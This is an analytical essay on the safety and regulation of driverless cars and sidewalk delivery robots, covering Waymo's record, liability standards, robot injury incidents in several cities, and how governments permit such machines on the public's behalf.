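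Waymo changed its software and recalled the old version. In November 2026, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which, according to Waymo, the corrected software was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

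Waymo has said it is confident its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman thinks the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse, though he does not show the calculation. The record over 271 million miles cannot settle the dispute, because only a tiny share of those miles involved stopped school buses.

The same is true of school drop-offs. To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers there, researchers would need to know how often human drivers hit children outside schools at 8:30 a.m. and how many miles they drive there at that hour. Waymo's mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages, so the company cannot adjust for the time of day. Until somebody collects better figures, the best evidence about how its cars behave near schools will come from individual cases and from the software's rules, which NHTSA can demand to see.

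### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without these cars. The government uses the principles when deciding whether to authorise a type of car and when monitoring cars already on the road.

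The second aim is about totals, and a record like Waymo's would easily meet it. The first is stricter than the comparison in Waymo's data, because careful and competent drivers are not drunk or looking at their phones. But it doesn't specify how to measure safety. It could be another average, which a company meets if its cars injure fewer people per mile than careful drivers do, or a rule about behaviour, which requires a car to slow down wherever a careful driver would.

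The second reading fits the phrase's origin better. In British criminal law, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and courts apply that test to one piece of driving at a time. They consider both what the driver should have known and what he did know. Waymo would struggle to claim it didn't know about the school, since its car had just dropped off a passenger in front of it. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, also tells drivers to go slowly near schools.

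The behaviour reading is also easier to check before a car goes on the road. An inspector can put a simulated car beside a queue outside a school and see how fast it goes, but would need many millions of miles of driving to compare its crash rate with that of careful drivers. Inspectors may test only the situations they think of, however, so a sensible regulator would want crash rates as well.

The Act's safety standard would not determine whether the girl received compensation, because Britain's insurer-first rule does not depend on how carefully the car drove.

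### Germany's positive balance of risks

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules are advisory, but Koopman and Widen report that German carmakers have relied heavily on one of them, which says that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. The commission calls this a positive balance of risks. If the cars meet that condition, the remaining risks that technology cannot avoid are acceptable under another rule.

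On Waymo's figures, its cars pass this test comfortably. But under the commission's rules, designers should also make cars drive defensively and anticipate danger, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. A car that brakes very well but doesn't slow down for a school queue would satisfy the first rule and fall short of this one. The risk from the extra speed on 24th Street is also hard to call technologically unavoidable, since Waymo could reduce it by changing a setting.

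Koopman and Widen treat a positive balance of risks as necessary but not sufficient. They also want companies to show that they have not shifted danger onto children, pedestrians or any other vulnerable group, even if total danger falls. The invented test district would fail this requirement, because deaths fell across the city but rose among the district's residents.

It is also unclear how large the improvement must be. One survey that Koopman and Widen cite found that people might tolerate automated cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is five to six times lower than the human rate, and its rate for pedestrians is about 13 times lower. By that survey, the public might tolerate Waymo's cars but would not broadly accept them.

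### Judging the computer as a driver

William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman propose applying the human standard in accident law. A court would treat the software as a "computer driver" and ask whether a human who drove the same way would have been negligent. If so, the manufacturer would be liable. This test doesn't require the software to have intentions or feelings, because negligence law already judges people by what they do rather than how hard they try.

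Their clearest example is a car that runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing while the person who switched on the automated driving an hour earlier is asleep. A human driver who ran the light would normally be negligent without further argument. Under ordinary product law, the victim's family might have to show what was wrong with the software and how the company could have designed it better, as the plaintiffs in Key Largo had to. If the court can judge the driving itself, the family only needs to prove that the light was red.

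The proposal would help the girl in Santa Monica less, because the robotaxi apparently broke no traffic law where it hit her. She would have to persuade a jury that a prudent driver would have gone more slowly past the queue. She could do this with the video and evidence about speed, without an expensive study of Waymo's code. Waymo could reply that 17 mph in a 25 mph zone was already cautious, and the jury might agree.

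Waymo could also argue that she was partly to blame for running into the road. California courts would compare her with other children her age, not with an adult, so the argument might not reduce her compensation by much. Koopman and Widen think software should in any case expect people to break the rules in familiar ways, such as crossing away from a crosswalk, and give Uber's crash in Tempe as an example.

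One objection is that a human standard is too low for a machine. A robotaxi has sensors on every side and never gets tired, and Waymo itself says its car reacted sooner than an attentive human would have. If the software ignored a child whom its sensors could detect but a human could not see, excusing the company would seem odd. The simplest answer is to treat the human standard as a minimum and keep product liability for cases where the machine should have done better. Koopman and Widen would keep both kinds of claim.

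Liability for individual crashes is unlikely to discourage a company with Waymo's record, though companies may object that it will hold back a technology that prevents hundreds of crashes. If Waymo had paid $1 million for each of the seven crashes that injured pedestrians, whether or not it was at fault, the total would be less than 3 cents per mile its cars drove. A company with a much worse record would pay much more, which is a reason to have the rule.

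## Sidewalk delivery robots in Tempe, Jersey City and Tallinn

The companies behind sidewalk delivery robots publish far less than Waymo, whose mileage and crash data let outsiders argue about its safety with numbers. Most of the evidence on how these robots hurt people therefore comes from accounts of single incidents by police, lawyers, companies and reporters.

### Tempe: a robot that reversed

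On 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, 73, was working as a parking attendant at a garage on Arizona State University's campus in Tempe. A delivery robot made by Starship crossed the sidewalk in front of her. She waited for it to pass, then walked behind it. The robot reversed into her and knocked her down.

According to the police report, as summarised in Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026), the robot began to leave, then reversed a second time and ran into Perez while she was still on the ground. Perez's lawsuit agrees with the report on this. She had a four-inch (10 cm) cut near her left elbow, and later complained of back pain and had trouble walking. Starship gave the police video from the robot, so the report may be based on more than people's memories. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* quotes a passage from the report in which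 the robot "heads toward" Perez again. That wording leaves open whether the robot touched her twice.

According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), Perez alleges that the robot gave no warning, that its software and sensors were defective, that Starship was using the campus as a testing ground and that her injuries are permanent. She is suing the company for both strict liability and negligence.

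Starship blames Perez's own negligence, her earlier injuries and a third party. If the police account is right, it will be hard to blame Perez, because she let the robot pass before walking behind it, as a careful person would. She had no way to know it would reverse unless it signaled, and neither account mentions a light or a sound. Her earlier injuries would not excuse Starship either, because American courts generally make a defendant pay for making an old injury worse. Blaming a third party could cost her more, because Arizona, like Florida, generally reduces what a defendant owes by any share of the fault that a jury assigns to someone else.

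Arizona law requires a company to have an agent who actively monitors each delivery robot and can take control of it. Perez is also suing the agent, whose name she doesn't know. Her complaint alleges that the agent either failed to step in or steered the robot backwards into her. It should be possible to tell which from Starship's logs.

Even an attentive agent could hardly have prevented the first impact. If the video delay and human reaction take 1.2 seconds, a robot at its top speed of 6 km/h rolls two metres before the brakes come on, and Perez was right behind it. The second reversal is much harder to excuse. Anyone who had just watched the robot knock a woman over should have kept it still, and if nobody was watching, the software should have kept it still. A rule against moving after hitting someone would also have prevented the dragging in San Francisco.

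Perez was at work, but she worked for the university and had no part in running the robot, so she could probably claim workers' compensation and still sue Starship.

After a Starship food delivery robot knocked down a woman who was not using the service, a Starship employee asked the police for her contact details. He wanted to offer her insurance information, which was useful, and "promo codes" for discounts on the service.

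### Jersey City: a robot that entered the road

Conor Shannon was cycling in Jersey City, New Jersey, when he collided with a delivery robot made by Avride. He broke his shoulder and injured his head. Sarah Ahern, a witness, says in News 12 New York's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) that the robot pulled into the street directly in his path. Shannon remembers being in mid-air but nothing after that.

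Avride declined to discuss the crash because of the lawsuit. It said that its robots are programmed to follow traffic laws and safety regulations strictly, but did not say whether this one had followed them. Several other facts that would help a court decide who was at fault are not public: whether the robot was using a marked crossing, how fast Shannon was riding, whether the robot's sensors had detected him, and whether a remote operator was watching.

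If Ahern is right, Shannon could have done very little. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers 5.6 metres a second and needs about 9 metres to react and stop. A robot at 6 km/h can roll a metre from the kerb into the cyclist's path in 0.6 seconds, before he has touched the brakes. Shannon may have known that robots used the sidewalks there, but he could not have inferred from this that one was about to leave the kerb.

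Ahern also says the robot's "eyes" blinked after the crash as it tried to turn and finish its delivery. A face like this may make a robot more likeable, but it doesn't show a cyclist where the robot is going. Ahern blocked the robot with her leg and photographed it before it left. Without her, an injured and unconscious man would have had to work out later which robot had hit him.

Shannon is suing Avride and Uber. His lawyer, Adam Lederman, says companies are using residents as "unwitting crash test dummies", and that this may be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring somebody. The second claim is doubtful if Perez's 2023 injuries are as bad as she alleges.

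### Tallinn: passengers who never met the robot

At about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports up to nine injuries, a figure from Tallinn Transport, the municipal bus company. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) changes this to "at least nine".

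The passengers could have held on more tightly, but they had no reason to expect the danger and may never have seen the robot. Tallinn Transport says that the driver and other road users noticed it approaching. He might have been able to slow down sooner, but a driver with right of way normally assumes that whatever is coming towards a red light will stop. Once the robot rolled out, he had to brake, because a bus driver who sees something low moving into the road in the dark can't be sure that it isn't a child.

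Starship, which operates the robot for the delivery company Bolt, blamed the dark, an illuminated advertisement, and pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from the robot's position, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026) adds that Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said a light sensor had not worked properly.

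Aaviksoo also said that "exceptional situations do occur", but these conditions were ordinary. Estonia's clocks had gone back the day before, the sun set at about a quarter to five, and it would be dark at that hour every evening for the next four months. Illuminated advertisements are common in cities. A robot that can't read a signal reliably in these conditions should wait at the kerb or ask a human for help. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, which protected people there but not at other junctions with a bright sign behind the lights.

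#### Whether the robot left the scene

Tallinn Transport says the robot left before the police arrived. One of its officials told ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." The company added that leaving without meeting the legal obligations of someone involved in a traffic accident may be an offence.

Starship denies that the robot fled and says telemetry shows it moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. In the Chinese report's slightly different account, the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes and then contacted a support team, who got it off the road. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reports that a camera on the bus recorded the impact pushing the robot across the road.

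Both sides could be right if the police took a quarter of an hour to arrive, because the robot could have waited ten minutes and left before they came. Andrei Novikov, a member of Tallinn Transport's management board, said the police would have to establish what happened and why the robot drove away. By late November, The Machine Record listed only press reports for the case, and no police or court documents.

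What Starship did in those minutes matters more than exactly how many there were. Moving a robot out of traffic is sensible if nobody is underneath it, but before sending it away, Starship should have found out whether anyone was hurt, made sure help was coming and told the police how to reach the company. None of the accounts shows whether it did any of this.

#### Who answers to the passengers

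IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* describes a crash in Tallinn involving a delivery robot and a taxi whose operator was about 15 kilometres away. Estonian law treats that operator as the driver, with full responsibility for the vehicle. A delivery robot that drives itself may have no such person. If the robot in this crash had to contact its support team afterwards, probably nobody was steering it beforehand.

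The passengers may not have to settle this to get paid. Estonia generally makes whoever runs a motor vehicle liable for the injuries it causes, without proof of fault, so the passengers can probably claim from the bus's insurer and leave it to pursue Starship or Bolt. A pedestrian knocked over by the same robot would have to claim against the companies herself. The EU's new product liability rules would not help her, because this robot was in use before they took effect.

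### How a slow robot injures people

Sidewalk robots have far less kinetic energy than cars. A Starship robot weighs about 35 kilograms, so at 6 km/h it has roughly 49 joules. A 1.5-tonne car at 30 mph (48 km/h) has nearly 3,000 times as much. This is the main reason to think such a robot will rarely kill anyone by hitting them.

But the fall itself can supply the energy that causes injury. When a 70-kilogram adult falls from standing, her centre of mass drops by about 90 centimetres, which releases around 620 joules, more than twelve times the robot's energy. If her head falls freely from 1.5 metres, it hits the ground at almost 20 km/h. A robot can knock her off balance with just a nudge to the lower leg, so tests that measure how hard a robot strikes a dummy's leg will miss most of the danger to someone like Perez.

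Reversing is especially risky because people expect a machine to keep moving in the same direction. The space behind a robot that is driving away looks like the safest place to walk. A car at least has white reversing lights, which most adults understand.

Sudden stops can hurt people too. Someone walking a step behind a robot this low may trip over it, particularly if they are carrying a box or looking at traffic. A robot that stops where people need to pass can also leave them in a dangerous place, as happened to a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh.

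The robot can also cause injuries indirectly, through other traffic, as in Tallinn. When a bus brakes hard, at half the acceleration of gravity, a passenger who isn't holding on moves about 60 centimetres forward relative to the floor in the first half second. That is further than most people can recover with one step. The robot's own speed and weight hardly matter in such a case, since a cardboard box in the same place might have made the driver brake just as hard.

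Robots have also damaged property at low speed. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) records crashes in Chicago and Valence that shattered glass panels. Nobody was reported hurt, but people stand behind that glass while waiting for buses. In Florida, a train destroyed a robot that had become stuck on the tracks.

These cases affect how a company should count injuries. If Starship counted only the people its robots touched, it would record one injury in Tempe and none in Tallinn.

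### What disabled pedestrians report

Perez could at least see the robot pass, but the blind and low-vision people whom Bhat and Zhao interviewed had trouble locating the robots. A white cane helps less with a moving robot than with a lamp-post. If a woman walks at 4 km/h and a robot comes towards her at 6 km/h, the gap closes by 2.8 metres a second. A cane that reaches one metre ahead gives her about a third of a second's warning, which is too little time to move aside.

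Wheelchair users can usually see the robot but may be unable to get around it where someone on foot could. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a powered wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship robot standing on the ramp she needed to get back onto the sidewalk. She wrote afterwards that she had to force her chair over the kerb to get out of the road. The university paused its trial of the robots.

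For *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities and eight people who work in robotics, then held four workshops that paired people from the two groups. The disabled participants felt they had to compete with robots for sidewalk space. The robotics workers said companies often deal with accessibility only after something has gone wrong.

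A small interview study like this one is a good way to find hazards that designers have missed. A company doesn't need to know how many wheelchair users a robot has trapped in the road before it programs the robot to keep off ramps.

A Starship robot is about 57 centimetres wide, so if it stops at the very edge of a 1.5-metre sidewalk, it leaves about 93 centimetres. American accessibility guidelines for sidewalks call for at least 122 centimetres of clear width. They are meant for fixed features of the street, but a wheelchair needs as much room to pass a robot as to pass a bench. Several Coco robots that bunched together on a Chicago sidewalk may have left no gap, although ABC7 mentions only that the path was crowded.

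### Designing for people without training

Since nobody has trained the people on a street, the robot's own behaviour has to tell them what they need to know.

#### Movement that people can predict

A robot should move in ways that people already expect from a slow vehicle. It should slow down before it turns or leaves the kerb. It should rarely reverse, and before it does, it should stop, check that its sensors can cover the ground behind it, signal and wait a moment. A two-second pause might have given Perez enough time to get past, and would barely delay a delivery.

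The hard cases arise when the expected behaviour is also dangerous. A robot that freezes whenever it is uncertain is predictable, but it may freeze on a ramp or halfway across a road. Designers have to choose in advance where it may wait. It should enter a crossing only if it can leave the road on the other side, and it should not wait on ramps or on the textured paving that blind people use to find the kerb.

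#### Signals

A robot needs both lights and sounds because no single kind of warning works for everyone. A small robot also needs a light or flag high enough for a driver to see over a parked car. Constant beeping would annoy people on a busy street, and they would learn to ignore it. They would get more information from a quiet sound while the robot moves and a different, louder one before it reverses or enters a road.

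The signal should indicate what the robot is about to do. The robots in Seoul instead sounded a horn until pedestrians moved aside, and people who could not tell where the horn was coming from would be least able to obey. Companies also should not make safety depend on an app that pedestrians have to install, for the same reason that cyclists should not have to buy beacons.

#### Giving way

Carey notes that Arizona gives delivery robots the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians. Even so, a robot should give way to people whenever it can do so safely. Two people who meet on a narrow path can look at each other, speak or turn sideways, but a robot can do little of this, and delaying a food delivery by a minute does no harm.

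A robot must do more than stop to give way; it must also leave enough room to pass. On a sidewalk 1.5 metres wide, a robot that stops for an oncoming wheelchair still leaves too little space. It would have to back up to a wider place or use another route. If a street has no wider places and many wheelchair users, the company should keep its robots off it at busy times.

#### A person who answers

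Starship states that its robots drive themselves 99 per cent of the time, according to 凤凰网. That figure can be hard to reconcile with a law like Arizona's, which requires active monitoring. A company could have one employee watch each robot and rarely intervene, but then it would save little on wages. An employee who covers 20 robots can give each an average of three seconds a minute. She can help robots that send an alert, but she will probably miss one that misclassifies a traffic light with high confidence and so sends no alert.

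Remote staff are a poor substitute for a robot that stops by itself, but they are still needed after something goes wrong. Passers-by should be able to press a button that stops the robot and connects them to someone who can see through its cameras. Vandals and bored teenagers will press it too, which would waste the company's time. Stopping the robot in the middle of a road would also create a new hazard, so the stop might have to work only once the robot has reached the side. These problems seem less serious than having a robot that nobody nearby can stop.

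#### Identification

Ahern had to hold the Avride robot in place with her leg to photograph it. A witness should be able to read a robot's number from several metres away, as she could a car's number plate. Many American states already require delivery robots to carry a number and the operator's name and contact details, but small print on the back does not help somebody lying on the ground as the robot drives off. A blind person needs another way to identify the robot, such as pressing its button and asking the person who answers.

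A company could test most of this before launch by asking people who have never encountered the robot, including cane users, wheelchair users and parents with children, to get past it without instructions. If they need an explanation first, the design has failed, because people on the street won't get one.

### The operators' case

Companies can fairly reply that three ugly incidents are weak evidence about the safety of a technology that makes millions of trips. 凤凰网 reports that Starship has made more than 10 million deliveries. Cars or vans making the same deliveries would also have hurt people, probably more seriously.

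A rough calculation shows how strong this argument could be. If each delivery by car would have taken two miles of driving, ten million deliveries would have taken 20 million miles. At Waymo's estimate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, those trips would have caused about 75 injury crashes. The incidents in Tempe and Tallinn in which a Starship robot injured somebody add up to two. Even if the press had missed nine out of every ten such incidents, there would have been only 20.

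But this assumes that every robot replaced a car, and Starship operates on many university campuses, where the alternative may be a courier on foot or a student who walks to the canteen. The benefit shrinks with the share of car trips that the robots really replace:

| Share of robot deliveries that replace a car trip | Injury crashes avoided | If robots caused 2 | If robots caused 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
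| 100% | 75 | 73 fewer | 55 fewer |
| 50% | 38 | 36 fewer | 18 fewer |
| 25% | 19 | 17 fewer | 1 more |
| 2% | 1.5 | About even | About 18 more |

(The table leaves out injuries that couriers on foot or on bicycles would have caused or suffered.)

The robots do better in most of these cases, and this evidence makes it hard to defend banning them everywhere as too dangerous. They may also help disabled customers who struggle to carry shopping home. But the comparison mixes injuries of different severity and doesn't account for who suffers them. Many of the people hurt in car crashes are drivers and passengers, who chose to travel by car. Moving deliveries from the road to the sidewalk could prevent many injuries to drivers and passengers while causing a few more to old people on foot.

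Filling in the table properly requires better figures. The federal crash-reporting order generally excludes sidewalk robots, so an injury like Perez's becomes public only if a reporter or lawyer takes an interest. The number of deliveries is also a weak measure of exposure, because a robot crossing an empty campus at midnight meets far fewer people than one on a shopping street at noon.

To judge the robots' safety, an outsider would need to know how far they travel on sidewalks and across roads, and roughly how many people they pass. Companies should report every fall and injury in which a robot played a part, including those on a bus. They should also report near misses and emergency stops, since serious injuries are too rare to give much warning. A survey of customers could show how the food would otherwise have reached them. The robots' cameras and logs already hold much of the other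 information, and a city could ask for it before letting a company add more robots.

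## Who may permit robots and driverless cars on the public's behalf

Cities do not always have the power to ask for such data. In 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature opened sidewalks across the state to delivery robots and left its cities little say over them. Representatives whom Philadelphia residents had helped elect made this decision on their behalf, without the residents themselves agreeing to share the sidewalk with robots.

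### Why representatives might decide

A government's permission is not the same as consent, because the people exposed to the risk cannot refuse or withdraw that permission. A majority cannot consent for a minority either. If 60 per cent of a town voted to let a surgeon practise a new operation on the other 40 per cent, those patients would still not have consented.

A patient can refuse surgery without affecting anyone else, but a pedestrian cannot keep robots off a sidewalk without deciding for everyone who uses it. Some people will therefore have to live with a decision they dislike, and a vote at least counts both sides. Governments can also hire engineers and demand a speed limit or insurance that no single pedestrian could get from a company. Unlike the hypothetical agreement that some philosophers rely on, a vote actually takes place, and voters can remove officials who decide badly.

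These are good reasons to let governments decide, and they can make it fair to expose even people who voted against the machines. But they hold only if the officials who decide are accountable to the people at risk and can find out what is happening to those people.

### Pennsylvania's limits

Pennsylvania counts a delivery robot as a pedestrian. The robot has a pedestrian's rights but must give way to people and cyclists on the sidewalk, according to *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, a guide from the state's transport department. It may weigh up to 550 pounds (249 kg) without cargo and travel on the sidewalk at up to 12 mph (19 km/h), about four times walking pace. Washington state's weight limit was 120 pounds, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*.

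A 100-pound (45 kg) robot moving at 4 mph (1.79 metres a second) has about 72.5 joules of kinetic energy. A 550-pound robot moving at 12 mph, Pennsylvania's maximum weight and speed, has about 3,600 joules. That is nearly 50 times as much, because kinetic energy is proportional to mass and to the square of speed. If a robot hit a 70-kilogram woman and they moved on together, the lighter one would push her to less than 2 mph and the heavier one to about 9 mph.

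A robot's energy indicates how badly it could hurt someone, but the chance of a collision depends on how many people it passes, how well it detects them and how quickly it stops. Suppose a light robot hits one in every million people it passes, while a heavy one with better sensors hits one in 50 million. The heavy robot would hit far fewer people, though it might kill one of them. Higher speed makes a collision both more severe and more likely. With equally hard braking, a robot needs nine times the distance to stop from 12 mph as from 4 mph.

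The robots that the company Avride runs in Philadelphia weigh only about 150 pounds, so a machine at the legal maximum may never appear there. But the legislature accepted that maximum on residents' behalf, and a company could introduce a much heavier model within that limit without persuading legislators again.

A company that wants to run robots on Pennsylvania's streets and sidewalks would need authorization from the state's transportation department, PennDOT. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1199* (2020), as the House amended it that September, an application takes effect automatically if the department has not approved it within 30 days. The company must give a city's government 30 days' notice before it starts, but does not need the city's agreement. Under the section on local powers, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, a city may ban robots from a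 street or sidewalk if it consults the company and then finds that they would be a hazard there. Otherwise the city may not regulate them, so it could not cap their number or keep them away at lunchtime.

New companies normally begin with a human operator within 30 feet (9 metres) of each robot. PennDOT's list shows Avride at that stage in State College, a university town, in January 2025. In September, PennDOT authorized the company's robots in Philadelphia, a city of about 1.5 million people, with only remote monitoring. Pedestrians there apparently had no initial period with an operator near each robot.

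### Chicago's pilot and San Francisco's ban

The City of Chicago (2022) described its programme as a way to learn how robots could fit into existing sidewalk traffic. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) reports that Coco's robots began appearing in two wards in late 2024, and that a second company, Serve, launched 50 more across much of the North and West sides in September 2025. According to CBS News, the permits require companies to report injuries, and both companies say their robots cannot exceed 5 mph.

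In early 2026 the alderman for the 1st Ward, Daniel La Spata, held an online meeting and surveyed residents about letting the robots expand. Hundreds replied, and 83.7 per cent strongly disagreed with expansion (1st Ward Newsletter, *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, 2026). La Spata refused to approve the expansion but let Coco stay in the small area it already served. People who dislike robots were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion across the ward. Still, he asked residents before the robots reached their streets, and their answers could change the outcome.

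The pilot ends after May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Those who want the robots to stay must therefore get the Council to act, but the companies can build up a large service in the meantime. In December 2026 Serve expanded into South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

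In 2022 Grocery Dive reported that Chicago would probably assess the pilot halfway through. In a petition reported by Robotics & Automation News, residents ask for a pause until the city publishes its findings on safety and disability access and holds a public hearing. That order seems reasonable, since a pilot is supposed to show whether expansion is a good idea.

The petitioners also have a good example of what a pilot should reveal. In March 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot crashed into Chicago bus shelters within three days of each other. Serve's chief executive said all three of its robot's internal sensors had failed at once. Coco said its robot's remote operator had decided to steer through the shelter, whose glass was hard to see. Serve then slowed its robots near shelters, and Coco gave its operators more training.

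San Francisco had been much stricter. It banned sidewalk robots in 2017, with at least one exception for a test, as Kingson (2021) recounts in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. The city's test permits allowed each company three robots and the whole city nine. Such a low cap protects pedestrians, but the city cannot learn from nine robots how a hundred would affect a crowded street, and residents who would have liked the deliveries don't get them.

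### A complaint in Philadelphia

Li Gordon-Washington, 25, was at a junction in central Philadelphia when an Avride robot delivering for Uber bumped into her from behind. She kicked it, and she says it came at her once or twice more. She had only a scratch, but she worried about children and older people. She then spent half a day trying to report it, making about ten phone calls, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*.

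Uber's support line did not seem to know that the robots were in the city. Avride offered to tell its insurer, although she was not making a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not the robots. The city's 311 line suggested that she file a police report. Federal agencies would not have helped her either. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested NHTSA, which replied that a sidewalk robot is not a motor vehicle.

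PennDOT has an email address for such complaints, but nobody she called seems to have known about it. The department did learn of the collision from Avride, which reported it within 24 hours, as companies must.

But a regulator that hears only from the company doesn't get the bystander's account. Avride said its robot made "minor contact" while finishing a turn, but left out the woman's claim that it kept coming. If she is right, the robot may have the same dangerous fault as the one that knocked down Trudy Perez in Tempe, and PennDOT would need to know that before deciding whether to suspend the company's authorization.

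PennDOT says this was the first such incident anyone had officially reported in Pennsylvania. The robots may be very safe, or few people may be willing to make ten calls to report a scratch. A government cannot tell which is true if it permits a risk without giving people a usable way to complain.

Each robot also carries a phone number and a QR code, but both connect people to Avride. Chicago added a robot category to its 311 service in December 2025, so residents there can complain to the city. The petitioners' separate form has collected more than 1,000 entries. Nobody appears to have checked them all, but they suggest that people will report problems when reporting is easy.

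### California's robotaxis

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night. The city's transport and fire officials had objected, partly because the cars had got in the way of emergency crews, and members of the public spoke for hours at the hearing. But the decision belonged to the commissioners, whom the governor had appointed, and the city had no vote.

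After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian that October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits. The city was also right about emergency crews, since NHTSA was still demanding a solution in 2026.

Yet Waymo, which received the same approval, has injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have. Its service grew to 1.37 million passengers a month in the state by September 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. A city veto in 2023 might therefore have led to more injuries. The commission's approval of Waymo looks better in hindsight than its approval of Cruise, which suggests that it should have judged each company on its own evidence and let each expand in stages.

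#### The freeway bar

*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the commission had also approved Waymo for freeways and that the company worked out procedures with the highway patrol. Public rides there began in November 2025. Waymo paused them in May 2026 because several cars had driven into closed construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company filed a recall describing more than a dozen such cases and later returned to the freeways.

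On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another active construction closure, on US Route 101. The next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

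The DMV acted within a week and did not wait for a car to hit a construction worker. It also kept the ban narrow. Waymo may still drive on city streets, and it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained person in the car. The ban will end when the company shows that it has fixed the problem. But the DMV had known of similar incidents in May, and Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that earlier corrective measures had not been enough, so construction workers had depended on an inadequate fix for several months.

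Hardly anyone outside the DMV had a formal role in that decision, and the public learned of it only on 17 November. In 2023 hundreds of people could speak, but their chance to do so changed little. An official who receives good evidence and can act on it quickly may help someone already exposed to a machine more than a long hearing would.

### Objections to deciding for everyone

When state law overrides local rules (preemption), the people who decide may not be the ones affected, because a city's residents have only their share of the statewide vote. Philadelphia and Pittsburgh together have about one in seven of Pennsylvania's people, so most of the voters behind the state's robot law may never encounter a robot. San Diego has a similar complaint about driverless cars. Its council passed a resolution in September 2026 calling for local control, according to San Diego Voice & Viewpoint's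 *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but a resolution cannot give the city powers that the state has kept.

States have a fair case for setting some rules themselves. Pennsylvania has more than 2,500 municipalities, and a company could hardly redesign its robot for each one. A suburb could also block deliveries that people on the other side of it want. These are good reasons for statewide rules on brakes, lights and weight, but weak reasons to stop a city from deciding whether a particular narrow sidewalk has room for robots, because the city knows far more about that sidewalk than the state does.

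Other states divide the power differently. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Local regulation* (2020) lets a local government ban the robots if it decides a ban is necessary for safety. Iowa lets local authorities keep the robots off particular roads and sidewalks where they would be a hazard, but the Iowa Legislature's *Regulation by local authorities* bars them from charging extra fees or setting other limits on hours or areas.

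Local control does not help everyone. Children, foreign residents and tourists generally cannot vote, and someone who works in Chicago's 1st Ward may live and vote elsewhere. Blind people and wheelchair users face some of the greatest danger from sidewalk robots, but they will nearly always be a small minority of voters. Because they can be outvoted, they need limits that a majority cannot waive, such as a cap on the risk to any one person and enough clear sidewalk for a wheelchair to pass.

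The benefits may also go to people other than the bystanders. A robot company earns money from each delivery and a customer gets dinner, while pedestrians have to step aside. Pedestrians do get some of the benefits, for example if the robot replaces a car that would have driven past. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are looking at ways to get data and revenue from the robots to improve sidewalks. Using the money to repair broken paving and add missing ramps would help many of the people whom robots endanger most. But a city that depends on this revenue would have a reason to overlook complaints about the robots.

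### Conditions for a fair permission

A government should tell people before it exposes them to robots or driverless cars, while they can still influence the decision. La Spata did this in the 1st Ward. California's 2023 hearing also gave people a chance to speak, though the city's objections did not prevail. Pennsylvania's bill fell short because it required notice to the local government rather than to residents. It also required companies to plan a public education campaign, but educating people does not replace asking them what they think.

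People also need enough data to judge whether the decision was sound. Under the Pennsylvania bill, a company renewing its authorization must give PennDOT a list of accidents and the number of trips each robot made. The public may request the accident list but not the trip counts, so outsiders can't calculate an accident rate. Two accidents would be alarming in 1,000 trips but might not be in a million. Waymo publishes both mileage and crash data, which comes much closer to what people need.

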